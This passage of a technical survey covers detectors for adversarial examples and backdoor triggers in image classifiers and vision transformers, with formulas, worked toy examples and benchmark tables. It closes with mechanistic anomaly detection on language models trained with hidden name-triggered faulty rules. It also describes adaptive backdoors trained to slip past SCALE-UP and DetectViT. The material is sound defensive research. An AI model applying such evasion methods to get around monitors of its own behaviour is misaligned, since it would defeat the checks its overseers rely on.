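Adversarial examples tend to have an unusually high M, and inputs with a trigger tend to have an unusually low one. Detectors for the two attacks therefore use the same procedure but flag opposite extremes of M. They also need alterations of different strengths.

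### Adversarial examples: predictions that change too easily

An attacker with a small perturbation budget often moves an image only just across the boundary between two classes, so a mild alteration can push it back. Most clean images lie further from a boundary, and random noise of the same size rarely moves them across. The alteration has to stay mild because heavy noise would change the predicted labels of clean images too.

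Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, alter the network instead of the image. They use dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, and leave it on at test time. The same image goes through the network T = 50 times, and each pass gives a slightly different list of class probabilities ŷₜ. The score is the variance of these lists:

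U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ‖²

If every pass returns (0.9, 0.1), U is zero. If half the passes return (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The theoretical support for the score is a result that dropout training approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Feinman and colleagues wanted the score to catch adversarial examples that lie close to the wrong class's training data, which measuring distance from that data would miss.

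The reported AUROC values of 0.85 to 0.93 on several image datasets come from a logistic regression that combines the uncertainty score U with a density score. The benign inputs included both clean and noisy images. The regression has to learn its weights from labelled attacks, so the combined detector isn't unsupervised. A defender without labels can still use U alone, but the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over many dropout samples evades it.

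*Feature Squeezing* (2017) starts from the observation that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that this spare detail gives an attacker room to work. A "squeezer" removes some of it. One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The score is the largest change that any squeezer q causes in the class probabilities:

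s(x) = max over q of ‖f(x) − f(q(x))‖₁

The prediction for a clean image might change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), for a score of 0.04. For an adversarial example, it might change from (0.10, 0.90) to (0.70, 0.30), for a score of 1.2. The method works especially well on handwritten digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding to two brightness levels returns a black pixel that the attacker has raised to 0.3 back to 0, which removes much of the attack.

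A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST test inputs and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 test inputs. These are hard to interpret without the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If half the inputs were attacked, 87.5% accuracy could mean a TPR of 80% with an FPR of 5%, or a TPR of 100% with an FPR of 25%. The original paper also limits its claim to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

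In 2019 Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann made use of the direction in which an output moves. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier calls it a dog. Noise then tends to raise "cat" relative to "dog", and by more than it does for real dogs. Let f_y(x) be the classifier's raw score, or logit, for class y. For the predicted class y and every other class z, their test measures how much noise η changes the gap between the two logits:

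g_yz(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

The detector averages g over many noise samples, subtracts the mean for clean images of class y, and divides by their standard deviation. It flags x if the result is above the threshold for any z. If noise normally moves the cat-dog gap by 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an image whose gap moves by 3 is five standard deviations above the mean. The class z with the largest excess is also a reasonable guess at the true label. Fitting the test takes only clean images, but the defender must estimate a mean and standard deviation for each ordered pair of classes, and there are 90 pairs with ten classes and nearly a million with 1,000.

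EPS-AD, which Shuhai Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't consult the classifier at all. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. At each noise level t, such a model estimates the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable, written ∇ₓ log p_t(x). EPS-AD averages this over noise levels to get the expected perturbation score:

EPS(x) = E_t [∇ₓ log p_t(x)]

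The result is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel value in the image. The detector compares this list with those for clean images using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples. Averaging over many noise levels should make the comparison steadier than using just one. The detector doesn't use the classifier, so it can protect several classifiers. But a builder has to check how the kernel, the similarity function used to compute the distance, was chosen, because the detector is no longer unsupervised if the kernel was tuned on known attacks.

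NoiFi (2026), a more recent method related to these four, applies the same procedure to shuffled copies of the residual.

### Triggered inputs: predictions that won't change

A backdoor trigger overrides the rest of the image in determining the model's prediction, so a defender can look for one by heavily damaging the image. The predicted label should change if the image is clean, but stay the same if the image contains a trigger that survives the damage.

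In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) superimpose randomly chosen clean images on the incoming image and compare the predictions for the blends. In their introductory example, they stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits and relabelled those digits as 7. A model trained on this data classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the predictions varied, but when they did the same with a stamped 8, the model predicted 7 every time.

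The score is the average entropy of the predictions, where pₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the n-th blend:

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 99 to 1 has about 0.08 bits. Low entropy is suspicious, so the anomaly score is −H. This score measures how sure the classifier is about each blend, not whether its predictions agree across blends. It works because the classifier is usually unsure about a blend of two clean images.

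STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered test inputs overall at a false positive rate of 1%, and it had no false positives or missed triggers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Gao and colleagues restrict the method to triggers that work on any image.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five copies of an image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at 1. The score, SPC(x), is the share of copies that keep the label predicted for the original image, and a high score is suspicious. The basic version requires only predicted labels and no clean data. A second version uses clean images to adjust the score for each predicted class, because images in some classes keep their labels under scaling more often than others.

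A toy classifier with four input pixels shows how the detection score works and how it fails. Pixel a belongs to the road sign, b to the background, and c and d to a corner of the picture. The classifier scores "stop sign" as 10(a − b) and "speed limit" as 1 + 20(c − d), where the term 20(c − d) is the backdoor. It predicts the class with the higher score.

| Image (a, b, c, d) | Original label | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
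|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign (0.3, 0.15, 0, 0) | stop | stop | stop | speed | speed | speed | 0.4 |
| Same sign, black-and-white trigger (0.3, 0.15, 1, 0) | speed | speed | speed | speed | speed | speed | 1.0 |
| Clean dark sign (0.11, 0, 0, 0) | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | 1.0 |
| Dark sign, grey trigger (0.11, 0, 0.6, 0.3) | speed | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | 0.0 |

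In the first row, the sign and its background are both fully white by ×7, so the contrast that made the stop sign recognizable is lost. In the second row, the trigger's white pixel is already at the maximum and its black pixel stays at zero, so scaling doesn't change the trigger. A threshold of 0.5 separates these two images correctly.

SCALE-UP gets the other two rows wrong. It raises a false alarm on the dark sign, which never washes out because its black background stays black. It also misses the grey trigger, which washes out at ×3. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports both problems in real images. Clean images whose main object was dark kept their labels at high scales. Triggers disappeared when their pixels hit the upper limit or merged with a brightened background. A faint picture blended over CIFAR-10 images had almost vanished at ×7.

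Guo and colleagues also give a theorem supporting the score, but it covers the limit in which poisoned samples become as numerous as clean ones. Most attackers could not add nearly that many, so the case for SCALE-UP rests mainly on experiments. Their measurements show that the effect requires a backdoor, since a model trained without poisoned data loses confidence on both clean and triggered images as the pixels get brighter.

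TeCo, by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues (2023), applies corruptions such as blur, noise and compression to an image at increasing strength and records the strength at which each one first changes the predicted label. For a clean image, these strengths should be about the same for most corruptions. A triggered image may keep its label under one corruption at full strength but lose it under another at the lowest strength, because some corruptions destroy the trigger and others leave it intact. The anomaly score is the standard deviation of the recorded strengths. For example, if blur, noise and compression change the label at strengths 3, 3 and 4, the score is about 0.5, whereas strengths of 1, 5 and 5 give about 1.9.

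IBD-PSC, by Linshan Hou and colleagues (2024), scales the model's parameters instead of the image's pixels. The defender makes several copies of the classifier and multiplies the parameters of some later normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. The score is the average probability that these modified copies give to the label the original model predicted. It stays high for triggered inputs and drops for most clean ones. Because no pixel is pushed to its upper limit, the method avoids the problem with bright or grey triggers, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

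Fu and colleagues cut the central region out of the incoming image, paste it into each of 30 clean images, and count how often the model gives the combined image the same label as the incoming one. They then do the reverse, pasting clean centres into the incoming image. Because the trigger's size is unknown, they repeat this for 16 region sizes. Pasting works poorly for triggers that cover the whole image, such as WaNet's warp, so they also measure how often the label stays the same under random noise at 16 levels. Adding the noise measurement raised the AUROC for WaNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.508 to 0.924.

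The newest of these scores uses only noise. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, add Gaussian noise εⱼ to J copies and average the largest change in any class probability:

RPP(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ ‖p(x) − p(x + εⱼ)‖∞

RPP scores how much a model's prediction changes when noise is added to the input, and a low score is suspicious. Three noisy copies of each input were enough in its tests. For CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, which equals the full brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1, so it obscures most of the picture. The noise also damages triggers: in one test, the BadNets trigger worked on every image without noise and on 77.4% of images with it. RPP screens training data, and it computes the score with a preliminary model trained on the suspect dataset. The formula takes one input at a time, so a defender could apply it to a deployed model, but would have to measure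 its error rates again.

### Results on test inputs

Guo and colleagues compared STRIP with the class-adjusted version of SCALE-UP on triggered and clean test inputs, adding lightly noised versions of both. The AUROC values were:

| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.947 |
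| Label-consistent attack | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.911 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.671 | 0.830 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| WaNet warp | 0.475 | 0.925 | 0.501 | 0.946 |
| ISSBA (different pattern for each image) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.949 |

STRIP detects patch triggers very well but does no better than guessing against WaNet and ISSBA. This is probably because blending in another image disrupts WaNet's subtle warp and ISSBA's pattern, which is computed for a specific image. Brightening an image preserves the warp's geometry until the pixels saturate.

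Fu and colleagues found that STRIP also fails on a BadNets variant for handwritten digits in which the trigger adds one to the true class, so a stamped 3 is classified as a 4. Blending changes the digit that the classifier recognises, and the planted label changes with it. STRIP's AUROC was 0.457, against 0.938 for Fu and colleagues' detector. Across 15 triggers, STRIP's AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.967, while their detector's never fell below 0.92.

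SCALE-UP performs only moderately worse when few training images are poisoned. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the BadNets trigger worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the triggered inputs that fooled the model and above 0.8 for all triggered inputs.

SCALE-UP and TeCo did much worse when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, tested them on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and weigh the patches against each other. They included two further detectors that alter the image. PatchProc (2023) manipulates individual patches and watches for label changes. BackdoorIDS (2026) masks more and more of the image and looks for jumps in the encoder's internal representation. Each cell gives the TPR and then the FPR, on test inputs:

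| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0% / 61.9% | 55.0% / 51.8% | 99.2% / 39.5% | 1.8–4.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7% / 30.7% | 85.0% / 42.0% | 91.8% / 65.0% | 0.02–0.07 |
| PatchProc | 90.6% / 18.4% | 87.6% / 21.4% | 87.0% / 26.8% | 0.7–0.8 |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.8% / 9.7% | 5.0% / 10.8% | 93.2% / 16.9% | 0.2–0.3 |

All three attacks use patches optimised for the model. In these tests, 5% of inputs carried a trigger. Out of 1,000 inputs in the BadCLIP test, SCALE-UP would catch about 46 of the 50 triggered images but also flag about 618 of the 950 clean ones. BackdoorIDS failed on TrojViT because that attack puts its backdoor in the final classification layer, after the representation that BackdoorIDS examines. Huang and colleagues were testing competitors to their own detector, so they had some incentive not to tune the baselines carefully,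 but the false-alarm rates are too high to dismiss for that reason.

TeCo, SCALE-UP and PatchProc also rely on checking whether the predicted class label changes. A captioning model doesn't output a class label, so Huang and colleagues could not apply any of the three methods to one.

### Re-tests on poisoned training samples

Lin and colleagues re-tested several of these detectors on a different task: finding poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set after a model had trained on them. The figures below are for classes of equal size, again with TPR before FPR.

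| Attack | SCALE-UP | STRIP | IBD-PSC | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% / 19.3% | 98.5% / 10.3% | 99.4% / 4.5% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| Blended picture | 77.1% / 20.1% | 84.4% / 15.6% | 97.9% / 5.1% | 98.8% / 6.1% |
| Trojan | 67.4% / 18.8% | 33.1% / 11.0% | 93.0% / 8.6% | 92.3% / 9.6% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 98.8% / 32.3% | 94.3% / 22.1% | 87.2% / 10.4% | 98.5% / 3.2% |
| ISSBA | 92.5% / 21.2% | 48.6% / 19.7% | 98.6% / 8.7% | 94.6% / 7.7% |
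| WaNet | 84.2% / 19.9% | 13.3% / 29.9% | 95.6% / 7.3% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | 45.1% / 8.5% | 22.6% / 16.1% | 69.0% / 9.5% | 95.0% / 16.2% |
| Adaptive patch | 80.7% / 30.0% | 88.8% / 19.6% | 92.0% / 10.1% | 92.2% / 6.0% |
| Adaptive blend | 79.9% / 22.4% | 87.6% / 20.5% | 86.7% / 9.6% | 89.0% / 10.4% |
| Narcissus | 67.3% / 19.5% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 93.1% / 24.7% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

SCALE-UP flagged 19% to 32% of clean training samples for nine of the ten attacks. Pal and colleagues independently got a similar result. With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP flagged about 18% of clean training images on CIFAR-10 whatever the attack, though only 4% to 7% on Tiny ImageNet.

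Five copies allow only six possible scores, which is part of the problem. If 10% of clean images keep their label at all five scales, the defender can't set an FPR of 1%, because any threshold flags either at least that 10% or nothing. Class-by-class adjustment helps a little because it gives different classes different scores.

Unequal class sizes increase false positives. A model trained on far more examples of one class tends to predict that class when an image is damaged, so clean images of that class keep their label. On handwritten digits with a BadNets trigger, SCALE-UP's FPR was 17.5% when the largest class was twice the size of the others and 84.3% when it was 100 times the size. According to Lin and colleagues, STRIP has a related weakness because clean images from small classes can have low entropy.

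IBD-PSC and RPP look clearly better here, but neither gets its false positive rate down to the 1% that a busy system might need. RPP's threshold was meant to allow a rate of about 5%, but the measured rate reached 19.6%. One possible cause is that the model had been trained on the clean images being tested but not on the reference images used to set the threshold. Models are often more confident about images they have memorised, and confident predictions change less under noise.

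The published results for STRIP on WaNet are hard to reconcile. On CIFAR-10 test inputs, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.475 and Fu and colleagues measured 0.510. Pal and colleagues measured 0.896 on training samples. Memorisation of training images may not explain the gap, because Lin and colleagues also used training samples and STRIP caught only 13.3%. The teams also trained their models differently. For example, Pal and colleagues left out the random cropping and flipping that Lin and colleagues used. No single one of these results is a reliable guide to how well STRIP detects warped triggers.

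### One test for both kinds of attack

Triggered inputs tend to move little and adversarial examples a lot, so a detector that flags only one extreme will miss most attacks of the other kind. Pooling the two attacks can also make AUROC understate how informative the movement score M is. Suppose M has a mean of 0 on clean inputs, 3 on adversarial examples and −3 on triggered inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. AUROC is then 0.98 for adversarial examples and 0.02 for triggered inputs. For an equal mixture of the two it is 0.5, although M separates both attacks from clean inputs well.

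The remedy is a two-sided test that flags both unusually high and unusually low values. The two sides have to share the allowed FPR. If the upper side gets the full 1%, the threshold in this example is 2.33, and the detector catches 75% of adversarial examples and practically no triggered inputs. If each side gets 0.5%, the thresholds are 2.58 and −2.58, and the detector catches 66% of each. The split can also be unequal. For example, an owner who trained the model on well-controlled data might give most of the allowed FPR to the upper side, which catches adversarial examples.

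In practice, one set of altered copies rarely works for both the upper and lower tests. Nearly all clean images keep their label under mild noise, so M is already close to zero and a triggered image can't score noticeably lower. Heavy blending changes the label of nearly all clean images, so an adversarial example can't score noticeably higher. A workable detector could use mildly altered copies for the upper test and heavily altered ones for the lower test, with a separate threshold for each. If the detector may flag 1% of 1,000 clean reference images, each test could flag five. The combined false-positive rate on that set would be at most 1%, and lower if both tests flag some of the same images.

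The rule about directions also has exceptions. Feinman and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep running BIM after the label changes, pushing the image deep into the wrong class. Such an image may be as stable under noise as a clean one.

Triggered inputs can also be fragile. Fu and colleagues added noise to traffic signs carrying a WaNet trigger. As the noise grew, clean images kept their labels less often. Triggered images lost theirs at lower noise levels, because faint noise broke the trigger while the sign was still recognisable, but their labels became stable again at higher levels. The same input can be unusually fragile at one noise level and unusually stable at another, which may be why RPP, which uses very heavy noise, finds WaNet samples unusually stable.

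In Pal and colleagues' test, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.138 against an adaptive blending attack that poisoned 0.3% of the training data. This is far below 0.5 because STRIP usually scored poisoned samples as safer than clean ones. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.862.

An attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid excess stability can also make it too fragile. Guo and colleagues added a training term that stopped brightened triggered images from getting the planted label. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, but small random noise then broke the backdoor far more easily, so a test for fragility might have caught it.

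Fu and colleagues' detector lists an image's results at all 16 noise levels and uses the local outlier factor, a standard method, to measure how isolated that list is from those of the clean images. Unusual fragility and unusual stability both raise the score, so the detector doesn't need to assume which one signals an attack. Fu and colleagues tested it only on backdoors, so its performance on adversarial examples is unknown, but the design suits detecting both kinds of attack better than a single average does.

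### The cost of extra queries

Each altered copy requires another run of the classifier. RPP needs 3 runs and SCALE-UP needs 5, while dropout uncertainty takes 50. The standard benchmark of image corruptions has 15 types at five strengths, so TeCo can take 75 runs if it uses them all. Fu and colleagues' detector, with 30 clean images, 16 region sizes and 16 noise levels, works out at 1,440 runs.

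The delay depends on how the copies run. Guo and colleagues sent all of SCALE-UP's copies through the network in one batch, and detection took only about 5% longer than ordinary classification because the graphics processor had capacity to spare. The batch still required about six times as much arithmetic, and a company that pays a provider for each query would pay six times as much. TeCo is slow partly because producing the blurred and corrupted images takes time. At up to 4.3 seconds per image, it is too slow for a vehicle's camera but could suit a service that reviews uploaded documents. Huang and colleagues' own detector uses values that the network computes anyway, and it took less than 0.02 seconds on the same three models, including the classification.

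Using fewer random copies takes less computation but makes the score less reliable. If half of all possible copies would keep the label, the measured share has a standard error of 0.22 with 5 copies and 0.07 with 50. The same input could pass on one attempt and be flagged on the next, so an attacker who can resubmit an image may try again. A defender can prevent this by deriving the random numbers from the image and a secret key, so that an identical image always gets the same score.

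## Comparing the model's internal processing with trusted examples

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The network can label both a genuine photograph of a dog and an adversarially altered photograph of a cat as "dog", but their activations may differ a great deal. A defender who can read the activations can compare them with those that trusted inputs produce. Most scores based on this comparison need only one run of the network, with no altered copies of the input and no second model to reconstruct it. The last method in this section, functional attribution, needs far more computation because it changes the network's weights and measures how its response to the input changes.

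### Distance from clean activations

Alongside their dropout score, Feinman and colleagues proposed a score based on density. Let φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let the xᵢ be trusted inputs from the class that the classifier predicts for x. The density around x is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A trusted input adds nearly 1 to the sum if its activations are very close to those of x, and nearly 0 if they are much further away than σ. The anomaly score is −log K(x), which is high when x has few close neighbours in its supposed class. If the bandwidth σ is too small, even clean inputs seem isolated, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over the gaps where adversarial examples might lie.

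Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of BIM. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the predicted label changed. Density can also reveal attacked images whose predictions are stable under dropout. On CIFAR-10, when BIM continued well past the decision boundary, 98.8% of the attacked images had a lower density than their originals, but only 4.0% had a higher dropout uncertainty. With FGSM, density fell for only 70.1% of images. These percentages compare each attacked image with its original, which a deployed detector does not have, so they are not detection rates.

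Kernel density treats every direction in activation space alike. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much clean activations vary in each direction and which of them vary together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean activations μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. With the sign set so that high values are suspicious, their score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

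s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a layer has only two activations. For clean stop signs, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input with activations (a, b), the squared distance to this class is (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. An input at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 0.4 / 0.36 = 1.1, while an input at (1, −1) has 3.6 / 0.36 = 10, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean. Neither activation is unusual in the second input, but clean stop signs rarely combine them that way.

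Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance with a result from statistics. If each class's activations are normally distributed and all classes have the same covariance, the best classifier has the same mathematical form as the final layer of an ordinary network. This makes the assumption plausible, but doesn't prove that a given network's activations follow it.

### Methods that learned from labelled attacks

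The best published Mahalanobis results come from a supervised detector. Lee and colleagues compute the distance at several layers, take a weighted sum, and choose the weights by logistic regression on labelled clean and attacked images. They also nudge each input towards its nearest class before scoring it, and tune the size of the nudge on the same labelled images. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reports that several other activation detectors also depend on labelled clean and attacked images. These include the combined detector of Feinman and colleagues and one based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how the distances to an input's neighbours grow.

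A detector's performance can depend heavily on which attack supplied its labelled examples. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that combined kernel density with the classifier's confidence, using a DenseNet classifier for CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against BIM was 0.968 when its labelled examples came from BIM, but 0.031 when they came from FGSM. In the second case, it almost always rated attacked images as more likely to be clean than the clean images themselves. A likely reason is that the classifier often has low confidence on FGSM images but can have very high confidence on BIM images, so the detector trained on FGSM learned to treat high confidence as a sign that an image was clean.

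The Mahalanobis detector did much better on the same test, although its performance still dropped against some attacks. On a ResNet classifier, its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.958 when trained on examples of that attack and 0.939 when trained on FGSM examples. Against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, its AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.781.

A defender without labelled attacks can use the distance at one layer, or weight all layers equally, but should not expect to match these results. In a related task, telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.939 with the plain distance at the last layer, and 0.991 with tuned layer weights and nudges.

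### Combining layers with p-values

JTLA, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, combines evidence from the classifier's layers without labelled attacks. It needs a set of clean inputs with class labels, separate from the classifier's training data. At each layer, it compares the classes of an input's neighbours with the normal pattern for the input's predicted class.

1. At each layer, the detector finds the k clean inputs whose activations are closest to those of x, and counts how many belong to each class.
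2. It compares the counts kᵢ with πᵢ, the usual share of neighbours from class i when a clean input gets this prediction. The statistic is T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / kπᵢ), which is zero when the counts match exactly.
3. It converts T into a p-value, the share of clean inputs with the same prediction whose T is at least as large. A small p-value is suspicious.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for every class that might be the true one, using clean inputs that really belong to that class.
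5. It combines the p-values from all layers into one value q for each class. Fisher's method does this by adding their logarithms.
6. It computes the anomaly score s(x) = log(max q_c / q_pred), where q_pred is the combined value for the predicted class and the maximum runs over all the other classes.

Suppose that for clean inputs predicted as "speed limit", usually 90% of the neighbours are speed limit signs and 10% are stop signs. With k = 10, an input with 9 speed limit neighbours and 1 stop sign neighbour has T = 0. If the counts are 8 and 2, T is 0.4. If they are 2 and 8, T is 13.6, which few clean inputs would reach. The p-value is necessary because a T of 13.6 could be extreme at a late layer but ordinary at an early one, where the classes still overlap.

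The last step uses the fact that a stop sign altered to be classified as a speed-limit sign is a poor example of a speed-limit sign, but may still be a fairly typical stop sign at many layers. Suppose its p-values at three layers are 0.5, 0.04 and 0.01 for "speed limit" and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for "stop sign". Their products are 0.0002 and 0.03, and the score is the log of the ratio between them, log 150, or 5.0. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class, even if the classifier predicted a different one, so at an early layer the same image could pass as a normal stop sign.

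Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values from neighbouring layers are dependent because each layer computes its activations from the one before. The combined q is therefore useful for ranking inputs but is not a literal probability, so the alarm threshold must be set using scores on clean data. Raghuram and colleagues also offer a harmonic-mean rule for dependent tests and a version that computes one p-value from all the layers' statistics.

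In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number photographs), JTLA had a higher average precision than five other detectors, including the supervised Mahalanobis detector, in almost every setting. Those settings included an adaptive attack. For unusual but untampered images, JTLA drops the comparison with other classes and scores only how poorly the input fits its predicted class. The Mahalanobis detector did better on these images, with the help of labelled outliers.

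### Attention heads that look at the same place

In vision transformers, a detector can also use attention weights. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the image patches, giving more weight to the patches it draws on most. On a clean image, different heads usually concentrate on different patches. Huang and colleagues designed DetectViT to detect two ways triggers disturb this pattern.

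A conspicuous patch trigger tends to attract all the attention heads at once. DetectViT's first score measures this overlap as the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads in a layer. A faint pattern across the whole image affects the heads unevenly, so some attend to much of the image while others attend to only a few patches. The entropy of a head's attention weights is high when its attention is widely spread, so the second score is the variance of this entropy across heads. For each score, DetectViT keeps the largest value across layers.

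A toy layer with two heads and four patches shows the difference:

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Overlap | Entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Trigger in the third patch | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Faint trigger everywhere | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its mean on a small clean set, which can come from an unrelated source. With 128 nature photographs as the clean set, it gave these results:

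| Attack | Attacked model | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT (patch) | DeiT-T classifier | 100.0% | 1.58% | 1.00 |
| TrojViT (several patches) | DeiT-S classifier | 90.8% | 5.94% | 0.95 |
| BadCLIP (patch) | CLIP image-text model | 100.0% | 0.17% | 1.00 |
| BadVision (faint, whole image) | LLaVA-1.5 captioning model | 96.0% | 3.00% | 0.99 |

Of DetectViT's two scores, overlap alone caught nearly all the patch triggers that the method detected but none of BadVision's, while entropy variance alone caught 96% of BadVision's. Neither score uses a class label, so DetectViT also works on a captioning model. Against five further attacks, including the label-consistent attack, DetectViT had an AUROC of at least 0.97.

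The detector raises fewer false alarms than other detectors on these attacks, but well above the intended rate. A threshold of three standard deviations should give an FPR of about 0.15% for each score if clean scores follow a normal distribution. When photographs of food replaced the nature photographs, the FPR ranged from 2.95% to 11.81%. Images from an unrelated source are easy to collect, but their scores may not match those of the images the deployed model receives.

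Huang and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep both scores low. For BadCLIP, the TPR fell to 0.32%, and the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 14.93%. They interpret this as evidence that an attacker can't evade DetectViT without destroying the attack. An attacker who can try repeatedly might still accept a trigger that works about one time in seven and almost never raises an alarm. DetectViT also depends on the special summary token that many vision transformers add to the image patches, so it doesn't apply directly to networks without one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the scores might also respond to adversarial examples, but they tested only backdoors.

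### From backdoors to unusual mechanisms

A classifier can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by recognising a trigger whose target class happens to be the true class. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag outputs produced by unusual internal processing, whether or not they look wrong. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022. Backdoors are its main test case because the experimenter knows which inputs activate the unusual mechanism.

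In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested activation scores on models with a subtler hidden rule. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two kinds of character on harder questions with new names.

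The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and no detector worked on all tasks. For arithmetic questions, at least one detector reached 0.97 or more on every task in both models. For questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.909 on Mistral and 0.494 on Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule.

Trying another activation score rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, a neighbour-based score, and at 0.99 with that of a score based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Its correlation was only 0.60 with the AUROC of a detector that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. A defender who wants a useful second detector therefore has reason to try one that measures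 something other than activations.

### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani test how well trusted inputs can account for the model's behaviour on a new input, rather than comparing activations. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, a small change to the weights should affect the model's behaviour on both in similar ways, whereas the effects should differ if one input relies on a hidden backdoor.

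The method has five steps:

1. The defender divides the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights w*, the defender takes many small random steps through nearby weights. Each step tends to keep the loss on the sampling set low and pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. After each step, the defender records the loss on every reference input and every test input. The true label of a test input is unknown, so the loss measures how strongly the altered model still supports the answer that the original model gave.
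4. Each input now has a trace, a list of losses with one entry for each step. The defender correlates the test input's trace with the trace of every reference input.
5. The defender averages the correlations and flags the test input if the result is low.

The random walk follows a standard procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (h/2) [β∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √h · noise

Here L is the loss on the sampling set, h is the step size, β controls how strongly the walk avoids raising that loss, and γ controls how strongly it stays near the trained weights.

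Here are the traces from four steps of an invented example:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted stop sign | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |
| Clean test image | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
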